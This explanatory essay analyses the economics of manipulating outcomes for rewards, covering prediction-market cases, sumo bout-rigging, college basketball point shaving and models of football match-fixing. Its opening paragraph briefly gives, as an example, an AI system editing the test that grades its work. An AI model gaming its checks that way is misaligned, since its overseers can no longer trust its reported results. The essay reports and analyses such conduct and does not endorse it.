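# Rewards for Unlikely Events and the Incentive to Cause Them

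## When it pays to cause the event you are rewarded for

Outcome manipulation means influencing an event, or the record of it, to collect a reward tied to the event. Examples include a boxer who loses on purpose because a gambler has paid him, the owner of a failing warehouse who burns it down for the insurance money, and an AI system that edits the test grading its work. Rewards for unlikely events are a special case, partly because they can be far larger than the sum the claimant risked, and partly because so few people collect them honestly.

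In a mild example, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call on 30 October 2025 by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that those words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. Futurism reported that prices for several of the terms jumped to just under 100% on Kalshi, a US exchange that lists such bets. Armstrong made the bets come true by reading a list, which took a few seconds, cost him nothing and required no knowledge of the future. *CFTC Committee Raises Prediction Market Manipulation Concerns* (Janvrin, 2026) reports that the following August he told an advisory committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, that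 it is "dangerous to have something that can be decided by one person".

Kalshi is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Traders can read a contract's price as the probability of the event. In *Information Markets*, Hahn and Tetlock (2006) describe a contract that would pay $1 if John Kerry won the 2004 US presidential election. On 16 October 2004 it cost $0.39, which implied a 39% chance. Macey and Enriques (2026) call the information in such prices the main social product of these markets. A contract's trigger is the recorded fact that decides whether it pays. In the Coinbase market, the trigger was the wording of the call.

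The base probability, p, is the chance that the event happens if nobody interferes. A fixed prize is the same size however unlikely the event was. Hahn and Tetlock, for example, imagine a school district offering a contractor $5 for every child whose reading score goes up by a set amount. A fair-odds bet pays the stake divided by p, so $1 on a coin toss returns $2 and $1 on a 1% event returns $100. Buying a prediction-market contract at a price equal to p amounts to a fair-odds bet.

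### The basic condition

Let R be the reward, and suppose that some action costs c and raises the chance of the event from p to q. A person who leaves things alone expects to receive pR. A person who acts expects qR. The action is therefore worth (q − p)R, and it pays when that sum exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty. If d is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine, the expected penalty is dF, and the condition reads:

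(q − p)R > c + dF

The value of trying to cause an event depends on how much the attempt raises its probability. If a bribe raises a team's chance of losing from 85% to 90%, it adds five percentage points and is worth a twentieth of the reward.

Causing a lot of damage also does not guarantee that q is higher than p. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection, the economist Robin Hanson describes Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would gain if the company's share price fell, then set off a logic bomb, a piece of hidden destructive code, in a thousand of its computers. The damage came to $3 million, but the company had backup systems and lost no data. The share price, which Duronio had no good way of moving, did not fall, and the authorities soon caught him.

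### Fixed prizes and fair-odds bets

When the prize is fixed, making an already unlikely event rarer adds little to the incentive to cause it. Suppose the prize is $10,000, an action that costs $2,000 makes the event 90% likely, and there is no penalty. If the event had a 10% chance to begin with, the expected net gain from the action is 0.8 × $10,000 − $2,000, or $6,000. At a base probability of 1% the gain is $6,900, and at 0.1% it is $6,990, only $90 more. The gain can never exceed $7,000, because the action can add at most 0.9 to the probability.

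A fair-odds bet behaves differently, because the reward itself grows as the event gets rarer. A stake of s pays s/p, so R = s/p, and the gain becomes:

(q − p)s/p − c = s(q/p − 1) − c

Once p is small this grows roughly as 1/p, so halving the base probability doubles the return on each dollar staked. Setting the gain to zero gives the stake at which the fixer recovers the cost, c/(q/p − 1). For c = $2,000 and q = 0.9 the figures are:

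| Base probability | Net gain, fixed prize of $10,000 | Expected profit per $1 staked at fair odds, before costs | Stake that recovers $2,000 | Payout on that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $0.80 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 0.1 | $6,000 | $8 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 0.01 | $6,900 | $89 | $22.47 | $2,247 |
| 0.001 | $6,990 | $899 | $2.22 | $2,225 |

The fixer needs to bet $2,500 to break even at even odds. On a 1% event, a bet of about $22.50 is enough, and each additional dollar bet adds $89 to the expected profit.

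The payout the fixer needs changes far less than the stake. Between even odds and a 1% event, the stake falls by a factor of 111, while the payout falls by a little more than half. Long odds therefore help the fixer by reducing the money needed up front. A bookmaker who caps winnings as well as stakes removes most of that advantage, because with R capped the bet is a fixed prize again and rarity no longer matters much.

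All of this rests on the large assumption that c and q stay constant as p shrinks. Many events are rare because they are hard to bring about, and no one could cause an earthquake for $2,000. The comparison works only where the same cheap action is available whatever the odds, as when an executive chooses which words to say. A commenter on Lsusr's *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, an essay about letting people bet on whether its author will publish a blog post, pointed out that if all outcomes are equally cheap to bring about, traders have the most reason to cause the least likely one, because it pays the best odds. In a real market, the fixer's own purchases also push the price up, which reduces the gain.

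### The penalty

The usual starting point for the penalty term is *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If the offence is worth Y and the penalty is F, the offender keeps Y if not convicted and Y − F if convicted. With a chance d of conviction, the average income from the offence is Y − dF.

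For a risk-neutral offender, who cares about average income but not how much it varies, only the product of d and F matters. A 50% chance of a $2,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine both cost $1,000 on average, so they deter equally well. But catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. Becker accepted the awkward implication that, if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously.

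Studies of seven felonies across US states had found that the number of offences usually responds more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk. But the same pattern would appear if offenders had no taste for risk and ignored small chances of a large fine, so the evidence supports frequent detection more strongly than it supports his explanation. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A fine larger than everything the offender owns also deters him no more than one that takes everything. Researchers have recently tested the trade-off between the chance and size of punishment on AI models too.

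A recent case provides real numbers for the condition. In July 2026 the CFTC settled with George Santos, a former US congressman who had traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address that February. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), the regulator found that he bought "Yes" contracts, asked his followers on X which suit he should wear to the address, and sold after the price rose. He then bought "No" contracts, posted on the day of the address that he was watching from an airport, and sold after the price of "No" rose. He gave up about $17,500 in profits and paid an equal penalty. He did not admit wrongdoing, according to another law firm, Foley & Lardner (2026).

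On those terms, the scheme earns $17,500 and getting caught costs $35,000. This is a weak deterrent, because a risk-neutral trader who knew the terms in advance would go ahead whenever the chance of getting caught was below one half. Kalshi then added its own fine of $71,356, as reported in NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The two sanctions total $106,356, which lowers the break-even chance of getting caught to about 16%. The calculation ignores the trading bans, which are also a deterrent, though perhaps a small one for a person with no further plans to trade.

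### Who collects the money

The condition describes one person's incentive, but the organisation paying the rewards worries about how many of its winners cheated.

Suppose that 2% of participants manipulate and that they succeed 90% of the time. For everyone else the event happens 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 participants, 200 manipulate and 180 of those collect. The other 9,800 do nothing improper, and 98 of them collect by luck. That makes 278 payouts, of which 180, or about 65%, go to manipulators. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If m is the share of participants who manipulate, their share of the payouts is:

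mq / (mq + (1 − m)p)

The result depends heavily on the base probability. If the same 2% of participants are manipulators but the event happens half the time, manipulators receive 3.5% of the 5,080 payouts. If the event happens once in a thousand times, they receive 95% of payouts. At a base probability of 1%, manipulators make up half of the winners when only about 1.1% of participants manipulate.

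This formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward, so it applies to fixed prizes as well as bets. A $10,000 prize for a one-in-a-thousand event is hardly more tempting to a potential manipulator than the same prize for a one-in-a-hundred event, since the gain from causing the event is again only $90 larger. But the manipulators' share of the winners rises from 65% to 95%, because fewer people win honestly, even if no more people cheat.

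The 2% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that everyone holds one bet of the same size. If longer odds make manipulation more profitable per dollar, they should also attract more manipulators, so m would probably rise and the share of winners who cheated would climb faster than the formula predicts with m held fixed. Even so, a 65% chance of guilt is a poor basis for punishing anyone, because an organiser who fined every winner would fine 98 people who had won by luck.

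### What the condition leaves out

Cheap manipulation of unlikely events seems to be much less common than the condition alone would predict, partly because exchanges often restrict how much a person can bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence that these markets are accurate comes from ones with strict limits on individual positions. That evidence is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the limits are removed.

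Hanson shows how an organisation might set such a limit. In the example, a company runs a market on whether a project will miss its deadline, and one employee could delay the project. The employee expects to gain professional reputation worth $200 if the project finishes on time, and the company thinks a $100 interest in finishing on time is enough to keep him honest. It can then let him pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late. He ends up $50 ahead if it is late and $150 ahead if it is on time, so he still prefers success by $100. The R in the condition is therefore the payout minus whatever the person loses when the event happens. Because Hanson's example limits the payout, the limit still works when the event is unlikely and the contract is cheap. If the contract had cost $1 instead of $50, the employee would still prefer success by $100.

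An exchange can also try to stop people who can influence an outcome from trading on it. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with any influence, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". This is hard to enforce. Akin Gump point out that far more people can influence a typical event contract than can influence a company's share price, and many of them may not realise that the rule covers them.

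Large bets at long odds also attract attention, so the chance of detection, d, is not constant. Sethi's *Guessing Games* discusses a trader on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, who staked $32,000 on the fall of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and made over $400,000 within days. The account was only a couple of weeks old, bet only on Venezuela, and became inactive after the contracts settled. Many observers concluded that the trader had inside information. Knowing about an event in advance is a different offence from causing it, but a fixer's bets would look much the same to an observer. The $22.50 stake in the worked example would probably go unnoticed, but it would only break even. A fixer who wants a worthwhile profit has to bet more, or bet many times, which makes them easier to spot.

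Accomplices make detection even more likely. Hanson argues that people with the skill to sabotage something and people with the money to bet on it have trouble finding each other, because every approach risks exposure. In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare*, he concludes that successful sabotage for trading profit is quite rare and seems confined to people who trade with their own money, do the harm personally and feel safe from detection. His evidence consists of cases that came to light, so it cannot rule out a larger number of undetected ones. These conditions are hard to meet when the event is blowing up a factory, but very easy when someone only has to decide whether to attend a speech.

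Conscience also deters people, and many would not fix a match for any sum that a gambler might realistically offer. Becker's model can account for this with a variable he calls a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act", though he says little about what determines it. Reluctance can also be included in the payment a person would demand. Lsusr imagines demanding $500 to change his blogging plans, and that figure covers reluctance as well as effort. Such sums vary enormously between people, and in an open market it is enough for one person to have the influence to cause the event and be willing to do it for a small sum.

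### Changing the event and changing the record

Payment under a contract is triggered by a record of the event, so someone who wants the payment can either cause the event or falsify the record. Suppose a school district pays a contractor for higher reading scores. He could teach the children to read better, which is what the district wants, or he could correct their answer sheets after the test and be paid even though their reading has not improved.

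The assumption that the cost stays constant as events get rarer is more plausible when someone can falsify the record of an event instead of causing it. Causing a very unlikely event is usually hard, but falsifying the record of one may be no harder than falsifying the record of a common one. Writing a false 99 on a mark sheet, for example, takes no more effort than writing a false 60. The figures for very low base probabilities look unrealistic for earthquakes, but they are more realistic wherever someone can tamper with the instrument or the records.

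In the Coinbase market, the event was someone saying certain words, so saying them was enough to cause it. Santos profited differently, by selling before the contracts settled, so he needed to change other traders' expectations.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) has the clearest measurements of record-changing in a prediction market. It studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up to its starting level or higher, and so collect the $1. The purchase isn't based on new information about Bitcoin's value, so the price then tends to fall back. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in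 the final ten seconds before each settlement. In windows where the bet was close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds.

When traders gave one side a 90 to 100% chance just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of late trading ran against it. In the basic condition, p was therefore about 0.01 and q about 0.34. A 5-cent contract on a long shot that wins 34% of the time returns an average of $6.80 for each dollar staked, before subtracting the cost of the Bitcoin trades.

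A burst of selling can flip a price whatever the seller's motive, so the 34% alone does not prove manipulation. Dai and colleagues also found that 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets (blockchain accounts) took $8.2 million in the affected windows. But they selected those wallets by their profits in the same windows, so the figure is not independent evidence of who the manipulators were.

A change in the rules provided better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket switched from settling on the price at a single instant to settling on an average, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. A push lasting ten seconds now shifts the settlement price by only a sixth as much. After the switch, bursts of trading against the favoured side no longer won more often than normal. The 921 wallets that the same selection rule identified in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in the affected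 windows during that time, but only $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since traders selected for a lucky spell tend to do worse later, but that cannot explain why the bursts stopped deciding outcomes.

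## Sumo and college basketball: fixing contests that are close to even

A trader who bet on an unlikely outcome in the Bitcoin market and then caused it collected many times the stake. People who fix sports contests often accept much shorter odds. At even odds a winning bet only doubles the money, so a fix is worthwhile only when the sums are large. The ranking system in Japanese sumo creates a large reward without any betting, while fixers in American college basketball made up for the short odds by betting heavily.

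### The eighth win

A top-level sumo tournament lasts 15 days, and each of the 66 wrestlers fights once a day. A wrestler with eight or more wins rises in the official ranking, and one with seven or fewer falls. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, put the annual income of wrestlers ranked fifth to tenth at roughly $250,000, that of the fortieth at $170,000 and that of the seventieth at $15,000. The lowest-ranked wrestlers also get up early to clean the stable, the house where they live and train, and to cook for everyone else.

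Most wins move a wrestler up about three places in the rankings. The eighth win moves him up about 11, because it turns a demotion into a promotion. Duggan and Levitt value one place at about $3,000 a year, which makes an ordinary win worth about $9,000 and the eighth about $33,000.

Suppose two equally good wrestlers meet on the last day, one with seven wins and the other with eight. If the man with eight agrees to lose, his opponent's chance of winning goes from 50% to nearly 100%, which is worth half of $33,000, or $16,500. The man with eight gives up a 50% chance of an ordinary win, and that chance is worth $4,500. At any price between those two figures, both men gain if they aren't caught. A wrestler may not keep his new rank for a full year, which would shrink both figures, but the eighth win would still be worth almost four times as much as the win his opponent gives up.

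Duggan and Levitt looked for such deals in the results of almost every official bout in the top ranks from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts involving 281 wrestlers. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and another 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% with seven and 26.0% with eight.

The excess came from the last few days. On day 15, wrestlers with exactly seven wins won about 75% of their bouts against opponents who did not need the victory, when the expected figure was 50%. The gap stayed about the same when Duggan and Levitt compared these bouts only with other bouts between the same two men, so weak opponents do not explain it. On earlier days, wrestlers who could still finish on either side of eight wins had a smaller advantage:

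| Day of tournament | Wins above expectation (percentage points) | Share of these bouts fixed, if fixing explains the whole excess |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 50% |
| 14 | 15 | 28% |
| 13 | 11 | 22% |
| 12 | 5 | 10% |
| 11 | none detectable | none |

The last column is simple arithmetic. If half of the day-15 bouts are fixed, the wrestler who needs the win takes all of those and half of the rest, or 75% overall.

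### Fixing or trying harder

A wrestler with $33,000 at stake might fight harder than one with $9,000 at stake, which would also produce more eighth wins than expected. The best evidence against this explanation is the same two men's next match. Wrestlers who had won when they needed the eighth win lost that next match about 10 percentage points more often than their surrounding results against that opponent would predict. Results were back to normal by the match after that. Wrestlers who had needed the win and lost did not do worse than predicted in the next match.

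Extra effort in one bout doesn't explain why a wrestler would do badly against the same man in a later tournament, and only if he had won the first bout, but repaying a favour does. Wrestlers returned about two-thirds of the excess wins to their opponents this way. Duggan and Levitt thought this was too little to be all the opponent received, since he would be giving up more than he got back. They suspected that cash made up the difference, but had no evidence of it.

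Former wrestlers publicly alleged match rigging in the spring of 1996 and again around the end of 1999. In the three tournaments that these allegations were most likely to affect, wrestlers who needed the win lost their usual advantage. If extra effort explained that advantage, it should have remained, because they needed the win as much as ever, but the chance of getting caught rigging a match had risen. Three tournaments are a small sample, though, and in one of three versions of the analysis the difference fell short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

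The advantage also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for a tournament prize, which could be worth $20,000 to $100,000. Such an opponent had much more to lose by throwing the bout.

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 who refused to rig bouts. When two of the accused met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely to win than in their other bouts. In bouts involving any of the 14 "clean" wrestlers, the man who needed the win had no significant advantage, whether or not he was one of the 14. If need alone made wrestlers fight better, the clean wrestlers should also have had an advantage when they needed a win.

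Some predictions about how wrestlers keep such bargains had weaker support. Pairs who met often should find it easier to trade favours, but the number of recent meetings made no detectable difference. A wrestler about to retire has few favours left to offer, so he should find it harder to arrange a win. Wrestlers in their last year did slightly worse when they needed a win, but the difference could be due to chance. These findings leave open how wrestlers enforced the deals, but they give little support to the idea that effort explains the results.

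Officials of the Japan Sumo Association had dismissed the allegations as inventions by disgraced former wrestlers. In 2011, the public radio programme The World reported that police had found text messages pointing to match-fixing on some wrestlers' phones. The police had confiscated the phones while investigating illegal gambling, to which more than 60 wrestlers had admitted. The messages made the allegations hard to dismiss, but they date from about a decade after the bouts in the study, so they cannot confirm the estimate that half of the crucial last-day bouts were fixed. Since the scandal, rigging has fallen to levels that statistical tests no longer detect.

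Duggan and Levitt had proposed removing the motive by making the eighth win worth the same as any other. They also saw that the association might not want to do this, because the jump in reward gives fans a reason to care about last-day bouts between wrestlers who have no chance of winning the championship.

### The point spread

When a strong college basketball team plays a weak one, nearly everyone knows who will win. Bookmakers make the game worth betting on by setting a point spread, a margin that the favourite has to beat. KSUT's *Economist claims to have evidence of point shaving* (2006), a radio interview, gives the example of a spread of nine and a half points. People who bet on the favourite collect only if it "covers" the spread by winning by 10 or more. If it wins by five, the people who bet on the underdog collect.

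The spread therefore turns a lopsided game into something close to an even bet. It also lets a player on the favourite take a bribe without losing the game, because he only has to keep the margin below the spread. Bettors call this point shaving, and it can be very hard to see. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) recounts how Stevin Smith, who took part in a scheme at Arizona State in 1994, said he did it. He avoided wild passes and terrible shots, because people look for those, and let up on defence instead.

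A single result is almost no evidence of a fix, since favourites fail to cover the spread about half the time anyway. Even a large number of results may not help much. If fixers corrupted 1% of games and always succeeded, the share of favourites failing to cover would rise only from 50% to 50.5%. In a sample of 44,000 games, that rise is about twice the standard error.

Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, looked for a more distinctive pattern in 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. He assumed that honest results fall symmetrically around the spread, so a 14-point favourite should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. A player who shaves points but still wants to win moves games from the upper range into the lower one. Strong favourites did land in the lower range more often than this assumption predicts. If fixing explains the excess, players shaved points in about 6%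 of games with a strong favourite, according to the University of Washington's *Basketball badness* (2006). Most games have no strong favourite, so the figure for all games is much lower. *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* puts it at at least 1%, which in this sample would mean at least 440 games, or around 28 a year.

### Does the estimate survive?

The argument depends on the assumption of symmetry, which might fail for an innocent reason. A team that is 20 points ahead with a few minutes left gains nothing from winning by 25. It can run down the clock and rest its best players. That protects the win but shrinks the margin, which moves games from the upper range to the lower one just as a bribe would.

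Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, tested this by looking for the same pattern in games where fixing was implausible, such as those with no betting line, where nobody can make money by keeping the margin below the spread. They also used movements in the spread before a game, which carry information about who has been betting and on which side. They found similar patterns in games where point shaving was unlikely, and concluded that teams' efforts to maximise their chance of winning explain the data better than corruption does.

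A later study, *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal ingame adjustments* (2018), reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It uses play-by-play records of the first half to fit a model of how teams look for scoring chances, then simulates whole games between teams that care only about winning. The simulated margins have the same lopsided pattern that Wolfers took as a sign of fixing.

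Very little of the 6% can be counted as evidence of fixing. If the excess is about as large in games where nobody can profit from shaving points, subtracting the innocent part leaves an estimate close to zero, though it is uncertain enough that a small amount of fixing remains possible. These replies show that the pattern is not evidence of widespread fixing, but they do not establish that fixing is rare.

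The sumo study had stronger evidence because Duggan and Levitt could identify in advance which bouts were worth fixing. They could also check whether the result reversed when the same two wrestlers met again, and whether wrestlers whom insiders had called honest behaved differently. Wolfers had only the distribution of winning margins, which more than one kind of behaviour could produce.

### The 2026 charges

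Heston was still defending his conclusion in October 2025, when the University of Maryland (2025) publicised the study again during a federal gambling investigation that reportedly extended to college basketball. On 15 January 2026 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia announced charges against 26 people. According to the Justice Department's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, more than 39 players on more than 17 teams in Division I, the top level of American college sport, fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games. *Many college players among dozens charged in point-shaving plot* (Purdum, 2026) reports that 20 of the defendants had played college basketball in at least one of the previous two seasons, and that four had played for their current teams within the past week.

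Prosecutors allege that the scheme began in 2022 in the professional Chinese Basketball Association. The gamblers Marves Fairley and Shane Hennen recruited Antonio Blakeney, one of the league's leading scorers, who recruited teammates. At the end of that season, Fairley allegedly left nearly $200,000 in cash in Blakeney's storage unit in Florida. The group then moved to American college games in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons.

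The fixers usually offered a player between $10,000 and $30,000 a game. They looked for players for whom that was a lot compared with what they could legitimately earn from their name and image, and generally for players on underdogs. An underdog covers the spread by winning or by losing by less than the bookmakers expected, so the bribed players had to make their teams lose by more. Their teams would probably have lost anyway, so this was a relatively small thing to ask.

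One bribed player out of the five on the court can lower his team's chances a good deal, but he cannot guarantee the result. The Justice Department's *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme* describes a game in March 2024 in which the score was level at half-time. Smith, the fixer, texted the player he had bribed to complain that the game needed to be "a blowout" and that the player was costing him money.

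In the older statistical argument, Wolfers looked for favourites that won by too little. Bribing an underdog makes the favourite win by too much, so these fixes would have weakened his pattern. *Failing to Cover*, however, reports two peaks in the distribution of results, one on each side of where honest games should fall, and interprets them as some favourites winning by too little and some underdogs losing by too much. That fits the indictment, but late-game strategy could also distort the results, so the indictment is much better evidence.

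The charges cover more than 29 games over two seasons, or around 15 a season from one group. That is about half the yearly number that Wolfers's 1% implied for his sample. The comparison is rough because bookmakers may well offer spreads on more games now, and other groups may have gone undetected. The charges don't establish how common fixing is, but they do show that a single small group can account for a substantial number of fixed games.

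Several of the main defendants have since pleaded guilty. Smith did so in March 2026, and on 13 October a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.1 million in restitution, according to Rybaltowski's *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison* (2026). He had also admitted illegally possessing a gun, so the sentence may not be for fixing alone. Hennen pleaded guilty the next day and is due to be sentenced in Philadelphia on 25 February 2027, according to Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026). In late October, another fixer, Roderick Winkler, and the former Southern Miss player Arlando Arnold also pleaded guilty. They are expected to be sentenced early in 2027, according to Rybaltowski's *Two additional defendants plead guilty in college hoops point-shaving scandal*.

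Players have so far received much lighter sentences. Dyquavion Short, formerly of New Orleans, got one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Tupikova, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*, 2026). Isaiah Adams, formerly of Buffalo, got six months and must forfeit $17,500 (The Jacksonville Focal, *Isaiah Adams*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted 18 to 24 months (Tupikova, *Isaiah Adams Sentenced in Buffalo NCAA Point-Shaving Case*, 2026). Cases against other defendants continue, and the allegations against those who have not pleaded guilty remain unproven.

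### Why even odds were enough

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that during the Chinese part of the scheme, a Philadelphia casino took bets on individual games that sometimes exceeded $200,000. Hennen texted an accomplice that nothing in the world was guaranteed except "death taxes and Chinese basketball".

If a fixer bets $200,000 on a college game at even odds and pays a $30,000 bribe, he breaks even when the bribe raises his chance of winning the bet from 50% to 57.5%, ignoring the bookmaker's margin. If the bribe raises the chance to 75%, his expected profit is $70,000. *Twenty-Six Charged In Federal Sports Bribery, Wire Fraud Case* (James, 2026) mentions wagers of upward of $450,000. With a $450,000 bet, he would need a chance of only 53.3% to cover the same bribe. A player could plausibly make that much difference by defending slightly less hard.

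With long odds, the fixers could have staked far less, but they would have needed an unlikely event that they could cause cheaply and a bookmaker willing to risk a six-figure payout on it. Point spreads on basketball games are a standard bet, and some bookmakers accept very large sums on them. However, *Widespread corruption in sports gambling* points out that local bookmakers generally refuse unusually large bets, so fixers have to use legal casinos, where investigators can more easily trace a six-figure bet on an obscure game.

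Wolfers proposed legalising bets on who wins while banning bets on the spread, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *NBA ref racism brought to light* (2007). This would have sharply reduced the 2026 fixers' profits. Suppose an underdog has an 85% chance of losing. At fair odds, a $200,000 bet on it to lose would make a profit of only about $35,000, even if a bribe made defeat certain, and a single $30,000 bribe would use up most of that. Fixers could still get even odds on games between equal teams, but a bribed player would have to deliberately lose a game his team might have won.

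## Football, tennis and baseball: which bets fixers choose

The college basketball fixers accepted even odds because bookmakers would take very large bets on the point spread. A fixer could also bet at long odds, or on a detail of play so minor that one person controls it. Economic models suggest that long odds should attract fixers, but records of suspicious football matches suggest that fixers choose the biggest betting markets. Two recent American cases involved bets on minor details of play.

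### Why a fixer would bribe the favourite

*Match-fixing under competitive odds* (Bag and Saha, 2011) models two bookmakers who compete on price and know that a rich bettor may bribe one of the teams. When a fix happens in the model, the bettor often bribes only the stronger team.

The reason is easier to see with odds written as prices, as in a prediction market. If the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, a ticket that pays $1 if it wins has a fair price of $0.80, and a ticket on the underdog costs $0.20. Suppose a bribe halves a team's chance of winning. Bribing the favourite cuts its chance from 80% to 40%, so the fixer can buy underdog tickets for $0.20 that are now worth $0.60. Bribing the underdog cuts its chance from 20% to 10%, so tickets on the favourite that sell for $0.80 are now worth only $0.90.

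Bribing a favourite need not cost more than bribing an underdog, either. *Match-Fixing in a Monopoly Betting Market* (Bag and Saha, 2016), which uses a later version of the model, assumes that the fixer pays only if the bribed team loses. A player gets his normal reward, w, if his team wins. If it loses, he gets the bribe but faces an expected fine of dF, the chance of getting caught times the fine. Losing is worth his while if the bribe is at least w + dF. That sum doesn't depend on how likely his team was to win, so a player on a strong team costs no more to bribe than one on a weak team if both would earn the same reward for winning. In practice, players on strong teams are often better paid, which makes the favourite's advantage as a target smaller.

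Let s be the fixer's stake, q the chance that the bribed team loses, π the price of a ticket on its opponent, and C the bribe plus the fixer's own expected fine. The fixer's expected profit is:

q(s/π − C) − s

The cost C applies only when the team loses, because the fixer doesn't pay for a failed fix and the authorities in the model investigate only losing teams. Fixing stops being profitable once π rises above:

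q / (1 + qC/s)

Here is what the formulas give for a stake of $100,000, a cost of $70,000 and a bribe that halves the team's chance of winning:

| Team bribed | Its chance of winning, before and after | Fair price of a ticket on its opponent | Fixer's expected profit at that price | Price above which fixing doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong favourite | 80% → 40% | $0.20 | $158,000 | $0.42 |
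| One of two equal teams | 50% → 25% | $0.50 | −$2,500 | $0.49 |
| Underdog | 20% → 10% | $0.80 | −$50,500 | $0.55 |

The last column shows the ticket price needed to prevent fixing. When the teams are equal, the fair price of $0.50 is just high enough. When one team is a strong favourite, a bookmaker would have to charge $0.42 for a ticket worth $0.20. Few honest bettors would pay that, and a rival bookmaker could win their business by charging $0.25. Competition therefore pushes the price down to a level where fixing is profitable. This is why close contests are generally safe from fixing in the model and very uneven ones are not.

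The protection for close contests depends on the fixer not being too rich. According to NUS's *Match-Fixing under Competitive Odds* (2020), a summary from Bag's university, the outcome becomes ambiguous when the fixer is wealthy, and either team may be bribed. This is because the formula divides C by s, so a larger stake makes the bribe matter less. Suppose a bribe raises the chance of winning the bet to 75%. With the basketball case's $450,000 bets and $30,000 bribes, fixing an even contest is then profitable at any price below about $0.71.

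### When the bookmaker gains from a fix

The results change if there is only one bookmaker. In the monopoly model, an even match is the least profitable for the bookmaker, who knows no more about who will win than the average bettor does. A fix makes the match lopsided. The bookmaker can encourage one by pricing tickets so that bribery is profitable, and sell cheap tickets on the bribed team to unsuspecting bettors. It loses money to the fixer but makes more from everyone else. In one of Bag and Saha's simulations, where only one team was corruptible and the fixer had a 50% chance of reaching it, the bookmaker's profit on an even match was 35% higher than it would have been with no fixer.

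When both teams might be corruptible, the incentive mostly disappears, so there can be less fixing even though there are more opportunities for it. This is because the bookmaker doesn't know which team the fixer will reach and has to offer attractive prices on both.

Bag and Saha (2016), in *Corrupt Bookmaking in a Fixed Odds Illegal Betting Market*, consider an underground bookmaker who does the bribing himself. He too does best by bribing the favourite to lose, because most of his customers want to back that team. This incentive is weaker when the authority investigates surprising results more often, since a favourite's loss is a surprise.

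Most of these models make the strong assumption that ordinary bettors never suspect a fix. This matters most for the monopoly result. Bag and Saha accept that if bettors grew suspicious of odds that looked too good to be true, the bookmaker would do better to keep the fixer out.

### Suspicious football matches, 2009 to 2014

The models cover only bets on who wins. By the early 2010s bookmakers were also offering bets on corners, yellow cards and penalties, and the European Parliament had called for a ban on these "side bets" because they seemed easy to fix. A player can get a yellow card on purpose without help, and his team may still win.

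Van Rompuy tested this in *The Odds of Match Fixing* (2015) with data from Sportradar, which monitors betting markets for unusual movements in odds. Between May 2009 and November 2014, Sportradar's system flagged 1,625 football matches as probably manipulated, less than 1% of those it monitored. For 1,468 of them, it also recorded which bets looked suspicious.

Almost all the suspicious betting was on the result, the total number of goals, or the Asian handicap, which gives the weaker team a head start in goals, much like a point spread. Betting on all three looked suspicious in 883 matches (60%). Side bets looked suspicious in six matches (0.4%), and in each of these, betting on at least one of the three main markets did too.

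The usual fix was for a team to lose by a set number of goals, which generally takes several players or the referee. Fixers were apparently willing to pay for the extra help to reach markets where they could bet more. Van Rompuy attributes this to demand. In a market with little betting, a large bet moves the odds against the bettor and draws attention, so a detail of the match that is cheap to fix may not be worth fixing.

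The side markets were small on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other. Over 120 English Premier League matches in early 2014, customers traded about £6.1 million per match on the main markets, £23,000 on cards and £2,400 on penalties. These totals count both sides of every bet, so the most anyone could have won on penalties in an average match was around £1,200.

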